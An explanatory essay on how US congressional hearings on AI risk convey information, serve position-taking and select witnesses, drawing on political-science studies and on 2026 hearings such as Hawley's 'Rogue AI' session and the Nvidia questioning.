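Many scholars have played down hearings as a source of information because committee members often do not seem to change their minds. Diermeier and Feddersen's *Information and Congressional Hearings* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000) starts from the possibility that the floor learns a great deal from a hearing even when the committee learns nothing. It examines whether an extreme committee, which the floor has most reason to distrust, can still give the floor useful information.

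"Information and Congressional Hearings" shows that a committee can reveal information to the rest of the chamber merely by deciding whether to hold a hearing, if two conditions hold. The hearing must take some of the committee's time or resources, and what happens there must depend at least partly on the facts. This also gives extreme committees a reason to specialise, which the chamber's distrust of them would otherwise remove in Krehbiel's account.

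An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a committee values action by the floor at 10 and needs an expected gain of more than 5 to justify the time and effort of a hearing. When a danger is serious, testimony convinces the floor eight times in ten, so the expected gain is 8. When the danger is minor, testimony convinces the floor only three times in ten, so the expected gain is 3 and the committee will not hold a hearing. If hearings took no time or effort, or if testimony were equally convincing whatever the facts, the committee would make the same choice in both cases, and the floor could infer nothing from its decision.

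In practice, hearings will not neatly separate committees with strong cases from those with weak ones. Once the full chamber starts to treat a hearing as proof of a strong case, a chair with a weak case has a reason to hold one too.

### A worked illustration

The next example also uses invented figures and allows for some bluffing. The floor thinks there is a 0.3 probability that some AI risk is serious and will act only if that probability rises above 0.5. Chairs, who know more than the floor, hold a hearing with probability 0.9 when the risk is serious and 0.3 when it is not.

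A hearing can come about in two ways. The chance that the risk is serious and a chair holds a hearing is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that the risk is minor and a chair holds one anyway is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. On seeing a hearing, the floor should revise its estimate to the first chance as a share of both:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21) ≈ 0.56

The floor now acts without having considered any of the testimony. Not holding a hearing would also be informative, because it would lower the estimate to about 0.06.

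Now suppose that publicity makes hearings attractive in themselves, and chairs hold them on minor risks with probability 0.7. The estimate after a hearing becomes:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.49) ≈ 0.36

This is a little above the starting point of 0.3 and well below 0.5. With these starting beliefs, a hearing alone can move the floor to act only if chairs hold hearings on fewer than about 39 per cent of minor risks.

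If an independent expert who is right 80 per cent of the time testifies that the risk is serious, the estimated probability that it is serious rises from 0.36 to about 0.69. Testimony therefore matters most when hearings are so common that holding one is weak evidence of serious risk.

Park also models a floor that starts out undecided between two policies and hears independent witnesses who are each right 80 per cent of the time. With one witness, the floor makes the right choice 80 per cent of the time. A second witness doesn't improve the choice on average, because two who agree strengthen the case but two who disagree cancel each other out. A third raises the figure to about 90 per cent.

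Park's main objection to earlier models is that they treat a committee as a single actor and leave out what members gain politically from a hearing. In Park's model, a majority member and a minority member each want a particular policy and each gain politically from inviting an advocate for it. Hearings become less informative as those gains grow and as the two members disagree more. If the floor leans moderately towards the majority's policy, the minority member has more reason to invite an independent witness, since solid evidence might change the outcome. If the floor leans so strongly that no evidence would matter, both members stop trying to inform it and grandstand instead. Park tested the model on students in a laboratory, and the results broadly supported the claim that polarisation makes hearings less informative. Students are a poor substitute for members of Congress, though Park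 thinks politicians would follow the model's logic more closely.

These conditions varied a good deal in 2026. The cybersecurity hearing on 4 June came before the surge of public interest, so Andy Ogles had relatively little publicity to gain from it, though frontier models were an obvious subject for his subcommittee anyway. By late September a hearing on AI danger was certain to get coverage, so holding one was weaker evidence of what a committee's chair believed.

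The absence of hearings is harder to interpret. In the illustration, it reassures floor members because chairs would have held a hearing if they had thought the risk serious. That reasoning fails when the people who control the schedule oppose regulation, so Mike Johnson's inaction in August gave Democrats little evidence about whether the danger was real.

### Signals to agencies and companies

A hearing can also be a signal to people outside Congress. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* treats oversight as bargaining between a committee and a federal agency. The agency does not know how likely the committee is to make the effort to draft and pass a bill overruling it. Hearings take effort, so they can help the agency judge. In the model, either committees of every sort behave alike and the agency learns nothing, or the agency can tell broad groups of committees apart and may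 offer a compromise.

This kind of signal is weak on frontier AI because it depends on a believable threat to legislate, and Congress has held years of hearings without passing a law. The model is about agencies, but an AI company deciding how seriously to take a senator's warning can look at the same record.

Researchers can seldom measure whether agencies respond to hearings, because agencies do such different things. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used an outcome they could compare across agencies, improper payments. These are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefits to a fraudulent claimant. They came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Both parties want to reduce them, and agencies estimate them by auditing samples of past payments. Using improper payment rates and hearings from fiscal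 years 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill compared programmes whose agencies had to testify with programmes whose agencies did not.

After an agency testified, its rate of improper payments fell slightly, on average, in later years. Congress has defined a rate of 1.5 per cent as significant, and the White House budget office has called a fall of one percentage point in a year a success. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of that. Across the programmes that audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite five statutes and dozens of hearings.

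Rates also went up in the year of the hearing. Ban and Hill think this is mostly because officials started looking harder and found errors they had previously missed. Similarly, a rise in AI incident reports after a hearing might reflect better reporting rather than more incidents.

Committees do not choose agencies at random, so a hearing might coincide with an improvement already under way. Ban and Hill checked the trends before each hearing and found no sign of earlier improvement, though they do not rule it out. They also interviewed committee staff, who described hearings as a way to tell agencies what to prioritize. One staff director told them, "Things aren't prioritized without public attention."

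*Congress in the Administrative State*, a law review article, is more favourable, arguing that oversight hearings significantly affect agencies and help elected politicians control them. The two findings are compatible if hearings are better at changing particular decisions than at fixing a chronic accounting problem. That would be encouraging for Ogles, who wanted CISA to carry out one executive order properly. But improper payments are in some ways an easier case than frontier AI. The parties agree on the goal, the law requires agencies to measure their progress, and officials have to come back and report. Congress has not agreed on what it wants agencies to do about frontier AI.

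### The closed forums of 2023

Members can also gather information in private. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed meetings between senators and invited guests, which he called AI Insight Forums. Their subjects included jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and one in December was about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios".

The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023) counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests at the first forum. The 13 included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as well as Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Microsoft and Google years before. The other guests included labour leaders and three people the article classed as researchers or advocates. One of those three, Jack Clark, was a co-founder of Anthropic, so the industry's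 share of the guests was larger than 13 of 22.

More than 60 senators attended, according to press accounts at the time, far more than any committee hearing could attract. But they had to submit their questions in writing instead of asking the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren complained that billionaires were lobbying Congress with "no questions asked". Josh Hawley called it "ridiculous" that monopolists were telling senators how to shape the rules.

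In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI policy based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. On frontier risk, it encouraged committees to work out when a model should have to be tested before release. It contained no bill and left legislation to the committees.

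### The argument against closed sessions

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, opposed the forums from the start. They argued against them again on 30 November 2026, the day before Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader (Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*).

Hickok and Rotenberg's first premise is that Congress should do its work in the open, so if senators have identified risks from AI, they should put them on the public record. They made this point to Schumer in a June 2023 letter, and they cite the 9/11 Commission, which valued public hearings and an open record even on matters of national security. But the commission also interviewed more than 1,200 people outside its public hearings, so its example supports using both hearings and interviews.

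They then argue that closed meetings favour insiders, since the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, while policy discussions often leave out people harmed by badly designed AI systems. The first guest list supports their point about executives. But holding the meetings in private did not create that imbalance, since a chair can just as easily fill the witness table at a public hearing with executives.

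Their premise about scrutiny is stronger. Neither the press nor the public could watch the forums or assess what the guests claimed, and the Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions. Any expert watching a public hearing can dispute a false statement, and a later committee can confront the witness with the transcript. Schumer's office published written statements from the forums, but these are only a partial substitute because they don't show how anyone answered a difficult question.

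Hickok and Rotenberg also point to the resulting roadmap, which they say emphasised funding, contained little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once. The emphasis on funding is consistent with the executives' influence. It is also what one would expect from two Democrats and two Republicans seeking the support of sixty senators, since spending is usually easier to agree on than regulation.

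Finally, they claim that secrecy helped to defeat legislation, because without public hearings the press and the public did not understand the proposals or the need to act. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. This is the least convincing part of their argument. Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one in May at which Altman testified, and Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Public concern has since grown without producing a law. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026.

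The usual defence of closed meetings is that privacy makes people more candid. A senator can ask a basic question without appearing in an embarrassing clip, and a company can describe a security weakness without revealing it to attackers. Privacy also helps bargaining. In *Making Deals in Congress* (2013), the political scientists Sarah Binder and Frances Lee argue that negotiators need room to explore trade-offs before their allies and opponents can attack each concession. Closed meetings also offer less publicity, so members have less reason to hold them for show.

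The forums were poorly designed to produce these benefits. Senators had to write down their questions, which prevented a frank exchange, and a room with 22 guests and 60 senators was too large for negotiating a bill. The defence applies better to small meetings, such as the round tables and briefings with AI laboratories that Ogles's committee held before its public hearing in June 2026. Members can learn the basics in private and then question witnesses on the record.

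Hickok and Rotenberg want the next Senate leader to commit to a series of public hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, teachers, parents and independent scientists among the witnesses, and to set a timetable for legislation. A majority leader can promise both. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, who was in the minority, invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks the following week. His invitation, quoted in the Journal's article in Hindustan Times, said there was "no question that Congress is far behind where we should be". The invitation let him take a public position, while the closed format let colleagues ask questions without an audience. But Sanders was also campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most intelligent humans. If Krehbiel is right, colleagues who knew this had a reason to discount what they heard at his briefing.

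## Position-taking: what members gain from a hearing

A hearing can be worth a member's time even if it informs nobody and leads to no bill. The political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard explanation in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). As a simplification, he assumed that members of Congress care only about winning the next election, and he expected them to concentrate on advertising, credit claiming and position-taking.

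Advertising means spreading a member's name and a favourable image with little comment on issues, for example at a ribbon-cutting. Credit claiming means persuading people that the member personally got the government to do something they wanted, such as paying for a bridge. Position-taking means publicly stating a judgement on something that interests voters, donors or other political actors. Mayhew observed that "politicians often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects" (quoted in Highton and Rocca, 2005, *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*).

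Members cannot claim credit for a frontier AI law because Congress has not passed one, but they can claim credit for smaller steps. In April 2026, Senator Hawley's office announced a unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee vote for his bill in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Even real achievements may earn members little, however. The working paper *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) reports that members who claim more credit are more effective lawmakers, but that few people notice the claims.

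Members can take a position without sacrificing anything, whereas a signal has to involve some sacrifice to be believed. A chair signals by holding a hearing on AI, but a senator who spends five minutes there denouncing AI companies is taking a position. Introducing a bill can also be position-taking.

The political scientist Ju Yeon Park uses "grandstanding" to mean a style of speech at hearings in which members praise or denounce a person or institution, take a policy position on subjective grounds, or ask a question meant to embarrass a witness. Park's opening example is Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican who used his time with the head of the federal disaster agency at a 2021 hearing on Hurricane Ida to complain about the border, inflation and Afghanistan. Positions taken in a newspaper op-ed fall outside this definition, while berating a witness can count even if the member takes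 no position on policy.

### Scoring a million statements

Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* covers 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, with more than a million statements by committee members. Park sampled 3,000 paragraphs and paid online workers to pick which of two sounded more like grandstanding. Of the 387 people who tried the qualifying test, 169 passed. Each paragraph appeared in 20 comparisons, for a total of 30,000.

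A statistical model turned these choices into scores. If two paragraphs have scores x and y, and b measures a worker's reliability, the probability that the worker picks the first is:

exp(b(x − y)) ÷ (1 + exp(b(x − y)))

When two paragraphs have equal scores, a worker is equally likely to pick either. When the first paragraph scores one point higher, a worker with b = 1 picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and a more reliable worker with b = 2 picks it about 88 per cent of the time. The model estimates the scores that best explain the workers' choices. Park then trained machine-learning models on 2,700 of the paragraphs and used them to score every statement from 0 to 100.

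The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores based on workers' choices for the 300 paragraphs held back from training. The workers also found the concept difficult. The supplement to Park's *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* reports that workers who judged the same pair agreed on 91 of 149 pairs (61 per cent), while guessing would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. Averaging many statements removes some of this noise, so the scores are a better guide to a member's whole term than to a single remark.

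### Who grandstands most

Park expected members to grandstand more when they have little power to make law, since they have fewer achievements to show voters. The results mostly fit this expectation. When different parties held the House and the White House, the same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority. Under unified government, the gap was about 1.3 points. These differences are modest, since a member's average typically varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another.

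Members also grandstanded more on some committees than on others. Park compared 564 members who served on one of the four most powerful House committees, such as Appropriations, and on another committee in the same Congress. Excluding chairs, who control most of the powerful committees' bills, members' grandstanding scores averaged 47.9 on the powerful committee and 45.4 on the other. Members of committees on foreign affairs and national security also scored about two points higher there than on their other committees, which Park attributes to the president's dominance of those subjects. Members grandstanded less when they chaired a committee or subcommittee.

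Grandstanding also varies with the purpose of the hearing. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more of it at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how agencies carry out policy. Many of the frontier AI hearings were about problems, so some grandstanding would be unsurprising even if the subject were not AI.

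### Whether voters reward it

Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, compared members with themselves over time. A one-point rise in a member's average grandstanding score went with a vote share about 0.07 percentage points higher in the next election. A ten-point rise would go with a gain of 0.7 percentage points, but most members' scores changed by less than five points between terms. Park estimates that a one-point rise is worth almost as much as three extra television advertisements.

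The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.13 points. Park checked whether members grandstand more because they are already winning easily, and found no link between a member's score and the previous election's result. But results were mixed when Park allowed each member's vote share to follow its own trend over time, and Park calls the findings correlational.

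The apparent reward for grandstanding also depends on the audience. It was positive in hearings where many members spoke, which Park takes as a sign of public interest, and negative in obscure ones. It was close to zero in 1997–98 and about 0.15 points per point of grandstanding in 2015–16, when most members used social media. Press coverage may contribute to the reward. On ten randomly chosen days in 2019, the Washington Post published 35 articles that quoted or cited members at hearings, and Park judged that all of them contained some grandstanding.

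Legislative effectiveness, measured by the progress and importance of members' bills, had no detectable effect on votes. Unlike voters, political action committees, which donate to candidates on behalf of companies, unions and other groups, gave more to effective lawmakers but no more to members who grandstanded. Members therefore have a reason to make speeches that please voters while passing laws that please donors, and Park worries that policy will reflect donors' preferences.

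Park's list of examples from the Post includes Hawley and Elizabeth Warren. In March 2019, Hawley attacked Google for collecting people's location data and told one of its executives, quoting an Eagles song, that "you can never leave". In July, Warren pressed a nominee for defence secretary about his ties to a weapons company. Both are senators, but Park measured the electoral effect only in the House, where everyone faces voters every two years.

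### What the visibility explanation predicts

If AI hearings mainly served to make members visible, four things should follow:

- Members should seldom introduce or pursue a bill afterwards.
- Their statements should be written for reporters more than for witnesses or colleagues.
- They should make little use of the testimony.
- Hearings should cluster before elections, when publicity is worth most.

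Statements aimed at the press are weak evidence of position-taking, because members who want a law also need press coverage. A member's failure to draw on a witness's knowledge is stronger evidence, although the member may have learned the same facts beforehand. A bill is evidence against position-taking only if its sponsor keeps working on it after the coverage ends.

### Hawley and the hearing of 30 September

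Hawley is a good test case because he openly sought attention. About five weeks before the midterm elections, his subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The day before the hearing, he published an op-ed in the Washington Post announcing a bill to make companies liable for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that they had designed recklessly. On the same day, Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

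At the hearing, Hawley repeated the argument in quotable terms. He said AI agents were a product and that their makers should pay if one crashed a hospital emergency room. He also said AI executives wanted to help write the rules and had proposed an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate. According to MeriTalk, his reply to "all of those proposals" was "no, no, no".

Hawley also said that Altman had declined to attend. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A chair who mainly wanted Altman's answers would probably have given him more notice, and Altman's absence gave Hawley something to criticise. However, Hawley had written to Altman about the investigation earlier in the month.

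The election timing fits the visibility explanation only loosely. Hawley was not on the ballot, since Missouri had re-elected him in 2024. The hearing also followed the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which would have been reasons to hold it in any year. Hawley may have been looking further ahead. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him in January as a potential 2028 presidential contender who was positioning himself as a leading voice against AI.

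Hawley's handling of the extinction claim is harder to interpret. Several AI executives had warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Hawley said he did not know whether they were right. He wanted to discuss holding companies responsible "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". Someone seeking only headlines might have endorsed the warning, and Hawley had used dramatic language before, in a June op-ed in The Free Press titled *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026).

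There are at least three plausible reasons for his answer. He may have been unsure, as many specialists are. He may have wanted to avoid a claim that could later embarrass him. Or he may have seen that the case for liability does not depend on whether AI could end the world, since a company can be made to pay for a damaged hospital either way. He could then also criticise the executives for predicting disaster while they avoid blame for smaller harms.

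The prediction that no bill would follow proved wrong within a day. By 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced their bill to hold AI developers and operators liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. But Hawley had announced his plan before any witness spoke, so the idea did not come from the hearing. He had made the same argument exactly a year earlier, when he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to let people sue over harmful AI products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025), he compares AI to a defective toy car.

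There is little sign that the testimony changed the Hawley–Murphy bill, though one day was hardly enough time to redraft it. Paul Ohm, a law professor on the panel, recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The bill kept to recklessness and missing safeguards as grounds for liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

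Other senators made more use of the witnesses. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several backed a call from Chris Painter, who runs the AI testing group METR, for more public reporting of AI incidents. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about legislative options for incident reporting. Rick Scott, also a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Under Park's instructions to workers, Moody's question would have counted as seeking information and Scott's statements as grandstanding.

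Hawley has also followed publicity with legislative work before. In September 2025 his office used the heading "Every Parent's Worst Nightmare" to promote another of his hearings, at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children (Senator Hawley's office's *ICYMI* (2025)). The GUARD Act, his bill on that subject, passed committee unanimously seven months later while bereaved parents watched. This does not prove that the hearing led to the vote, and protecting children is easier to agree on than regulating frontier models. But it makes publicity a poor guide to whether Hawley means to legislate.

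### The Nvidia hearing

The Senate Banking Committee's questioning of Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 is a harder case. The committee was examining a security scandal involving Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, and whether advanced chips had reached China. The hearing did not deal with the behaviour of AI models.

The scandal had plenty to attract publicity. Huang admitted an affair with the suspected Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues record that on election night, when someone called for televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already joked that printing Congress's subpoenas would require planting new forests.

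The hearing took place a month after the midterms, almost two years before the next congressional elections, so electoral timing cannot explain it. Chip legislation did not depend on it either, since members had already circulated proposals for the annual defence bill in November. Before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power abroad. Nvidia may have acted partly because it expected hostile questions, but it also had customers, investigators and its share price to worry about.

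Warren argued for wider regulation of the industry. AP reports that she presented Nvidia as an example of why technology billionaires cannot police themselves. Her statement relied on "Mr. Huang's actions" before the hearing, so it did not depend on what he told the committee. This fits the prediction that members make little use of testimony. She also belonged to the minority under unified government. Park found that the gap in grandstanding between minority and majority members of the House was wider under those conditions.

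Still, her argument had some substance. Huang was one of the executives who had signed Trump's voluntary accord in September. Such an accord depends on whether its signatories are trustworthy, so evidence about Huang's conduct is relevant to whether Congress should rely on it. That evidence does not show how dangerous frontier models are or whether their developers test them properly. Counting the session as a hearing on frontier AI risk would exaggerate how much Congress had examined that risk, although AP reported that Huang's testimony had added to the sense of urgency about AI.

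### How a public position can help to pass a law

Some position-taking may be useful preparation for a law. A member who has publicly promised to regulate AI may look inconsistent if they later vote against regulation, since journalists and opponents can repeat the promise. Public positions also help sponsors find allies and estimate how many votes they have.

This argument has some force because Democrats, who won at least 56 Senate seats, will need up to four Republicans to end debate on most bills in 2027. Hawley has already joined Durbin on product liability, Richard Blumenthal on testing advanced AI and Murphy on hacking. At the hearing Blumenthal urged colleagues to support the testing bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, the panel's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough.

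The Republican side was less promising. Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed competition with China, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Moody's questions suggested some interest in incident reporting, but that is far from a commitment to vote for it. Hawley's work with three different Democrats on three bills is better evidence that he can find partners than that any one bill has a coalition behind it.

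A commitment can also make agreement harder. Hawley has publicly rejected any antitrust exemption and any role for AI companies in writing the rules. If a compromise in 2027 included a narrow exemption to let companies share safety information, he would have to oppose it or explain why he had changed his mind. Scott and Ernst have similarly made it harder for themselves to support strict regulation. This supports Binder and Lee's argument for negotiating in private.

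It is hard to tell whether a promise has constrained the member who made it. Hawley's proposals have been consistent for a year, which could be because his public statements constrained him or because he believed in liability all along. The constraint would be visible only if he had a strong reason to back down and did not.

The usual test of sincerity, whether a position hurts the member politically, is also inconclusive. Hawley disagreed with Trump and much of his own party, which would hurt most Republican senators but could help him if he wants to run for president as a critic of the technology industry. Warren's demand for regulation is likewise consistent with both her long-standing views and her party's interest in attacking Trump's handling of Nvidia.

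Park's scores cannot separate these motives, because members can use the same words whether their denunciations are sincere or calculated. Their less visible work would be more informative. A senator who accepted weaker terms to win votes, or helped pass a bill under someone else's name, would be giving up publicity for the sake of a law. Hawley could do either in 2027, when he will no longer have a chair's power to call hearings.

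## Who chooses the witnesses, and why

The committee chair who calls a hearing also chooses its subject and most of its witnesses, usually from names the majority's staff has collected. Other members of the majority can suggest witnesses, but the chair decides whom to invite, and no outsider has a right to testify. Witness lists are therefore good evidence of what a committee wanted to hear. But committees invite more company executives to some kinds of hearing than to others, whatever the subject, so a panel full of executives may be weak evidence of how Congress sees AI.

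### The rules for invitations

Since 1970, the minority members of a committee have been able to claim at least one day of a hearing for witnesses of their own choice. They seldom need to, because chairs usually let them choose a witness for the main panel. House panels often have three majority witnesses and one minority witness, and Senate panels tend to be more even, although no rule fixes either ratio. The minority can use this right only when the majority has scheduled a hearing. In August 2026, House Democrats who wanted AI executives under oath could not use it because no hearing was scheduled.

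Witnesses normally submit a written statement at least a day ahead and summarise it aloud in about five minutes. The statement goes into the published record even if nobody asks about it. House rules require witnesses from outside government to file a CV and disclose any federal grant, federal contract or foreign government money from the previous three years that relates to the hearing. They must also say whether they are an officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees. Neither chamber generally requires a professor or think-tank scholar to disclose a private grant from an AI company, so witnesses can have financial ties that their stated affiliations don't show.

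The chair can put witnesses under oath, which exposes them to prosecution for perjury, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath.

### Sixty years of witness lists

For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of House, Senate and joint committees from 1960 to 2018. To classify the witnesses, they compiled about a million names of organisations from lobbying records, campaign donations, lists of federal agencies and foreign governments, and a directory of Washington lobbies. They sorted the organisations into 18 types and matched them to the witnesses by software and by hand. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

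Federal officials were the largest group of witnesses, at 25 per cent, according to Ban and colleagues. State and local officials made up nearly 11 per cent, corporations 9 per cent, universities and think tanks 8 per cent, nonprofit organisations 8 per cent, trade associations 6 per cent and labour unions 2 per cent. The share from universities and think tanks grew gradually over the period, while the shares from local government and membership associations, such as veterans' groups, shrank.

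The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the Congress of 1977–78, but by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many as at its peak. Committees also differ in whom they invite. Business witnesses are relatively common at Banking and at Energy and Commerce, while federal officials dominate Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. Hearings on an AI bill would therefore probably include more companies at Energy and Commerce than at Foreign Affairs, even if the two chairs held the same views.

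Affiliation is a rough guide to what a witness will say. Ban and colleagues could not reliably measure the ideology of so many people, so they used affiliation, which committees know when they send invitations. The categories are especially imprecise for AI. A safety researcher at Anthropic and the company's lobbyist would both count as corporate witnesses. The head of a nonprofit testing group such as METR would be in a different category from a professor who does similar work, and a researcher who had just left an AI lab might count as an ordinary citizen.

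### Measuring what witnesses contribute

To check whether different types of witness provide different information, Ban and colleagues looked for what Esterling called analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. This includes a claim like "This rule would delay releases by six months" but not a parent's account of losing a child.

The researchers could not check every claim, so they calculated what share of each witness's words at House hearings from 1997 to 2016 appeared on a list. The list combined reasoning terms from a standard dictionary, words common in the information-seeking statements Park had identified, and other words with similar stems. They then compared witness types, allowing for differences between committees, issues and Congresses.

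Federal officials and witnesses from think tanks and universities had the highest shares of analytical words, while individual citizens and religious representatives had the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was modest, at 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method also does not distinguish sound analysis from misleading analysis that uses the same vocabulary. An AI executive who discusses evidence, probabilities and estimates would score well even if the estimates served the company. Ban and colleagues also accept that personal testimony helps politicians understand how a policy affects their constituents.

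In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You (2024) add that the information in testimony depends on the setting as well as the witness. Testimony contained a larger share of analytical language when more members attended and spoke, and a smaller share when the committee was more polarised. At recent House hearings on climate change, the types of witness who used more analytical language also cited more research, which gives some support to counting analytical words as a measure of information.

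### Hearings with and without a bill

Ban and colleagues used House hearings about legislation to test their explanations of who gets invited to testify. Some were exploratory hearings to prepare for a possible law, and others were on bills already before the committee. The researchers expected chairs to want different things from the two kinds. Before a committee has a bill to defend, its members are freer to ask experts what might work. Once it has one, they want to know who will support it, who will oppose it and whether it can pass.

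Hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses than exploratory hearings, and a larger share of them came from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Exploratory hearings had larger shares of federal officials, researchers and corporations.

Bill hearings also had a more varied mix of witnesses. Ban and colleagues measured variety by squaring each type's share of the panel, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. A panel of three company executives and one professor scores:

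1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375

A panel of four witnesses of four different types scores 0.75, and a panel made up entirely of executives scores zero. The score measures how many kinds of organisation a committee heard from but not whether the witnesses disagreed, so four witnesses of different types who all oppose a bill still score 0.75.

Expert campaigners may be an exception to the general pattern. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* summarises research on every House environmental protection hearing from 1988 to 2014. On average, committees invited about one more environmental group when they were considering a bill than when they were not. At a 2011 bill hearing on protecting tigers, rhinos, apes and turtles, four of the six witnesses came from environmental groups. Two months later, the same committee held an exploratory hearing on oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge,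 and its witnesses included a labour union and a logistics company. The average is stronger evidence than this pair of hearings, because oil drilling affects far more industries than turtle conservation does, and that may explain the contrast better than the presence of a bill.

### Divided government and the loss of staff

Federal agencies know a great deal about policy, but the president appoints their leaders, so Ban and colleagues expected a House majority to call on agencies less often when the other party held the White House. Under divided government, federal officials' share of witnesses did fall, by 2.6 percentage points. The share from universities and think tanks rose by two points, from an average of 9.3 per cent, and the share from Congress itself, including its support agencies, rose by about one point. The drop in officials was concentrated on subjects that the president had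 stressed in State of the Union speeches.

Committees also need staff who can find suitable experts. From 1972 the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for Congress and helped committees navigate scientific disagreements. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished it and cut committee staff. Ban and colleagues compared two committees that had relied on the office heavily, Science and Energy and Commerce, with committees that had used it little. The two heavy users did not make up for the lost advice by inviting more researchers. Researchers' share of their witnesses, which had averaged 7.3 per cent before the change, fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the other committees and stayed down in the following Congresses.

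The comparison has only two committees on one side, and both got new Republican chairs at the same time, who may have wanted fewer scientists for their own reasons. Still, these two committees have the strongest claims in the House to jurisdiction over AI legislation. A chair with few technical staff will find it easier to invite a company with a Washington office than to identify the right specialist at a university.

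Invited witnesses do not always get a fair hearing. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, particularly those from think tanks and on polarised subjects. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university.

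### Academics and new subjects

University researchers write for each other, often in technical language, and take years to publish. In an undated working paper, *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Connor Dye asks why Congress invites them anyway. He argues that peer review rewards originality, whether or not any politician is interested. Think tanks depend on donors who want to see influence, and agencies depend on politicians for their budgets, so both have reason to wait until a problem has political attention. When a new problem reaches Congress, academics may be among the few people who have already studied it.

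Dye tested this on about 57,000 hearings from 1969 to 2021. He counted only research staff at the most research-intensive universities and left out presidents and deans, who usually speak for their institutions. These academics appeared at 21 per cent of hearings, where they made up an average of 18 per cent of the panel.

To measure how new a subject was, Dye compared the Policy Agendas Project's summary of each hearing with its summaries of earlier hearings in the same policy area. He counted the words that had never appeared before, calculated how often the other words had appeared, and used software that compares the meanings of texts to measure how much the hearing differed from recent ones. On all three measures, academics made up a larger share of the panel when the subject was newer. Think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share.

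The third measure runs from about 0 to 1, and a typical range is from 0.3 to 0.62. Dye's estimate implies that moving across this range multiplies the odds of a witness being an academic by:

exp(1.113 × 0.32) ≈ 1.43

For a committee whose panels were 10 per cent academic, this would mean an increase to about 14 per cent.

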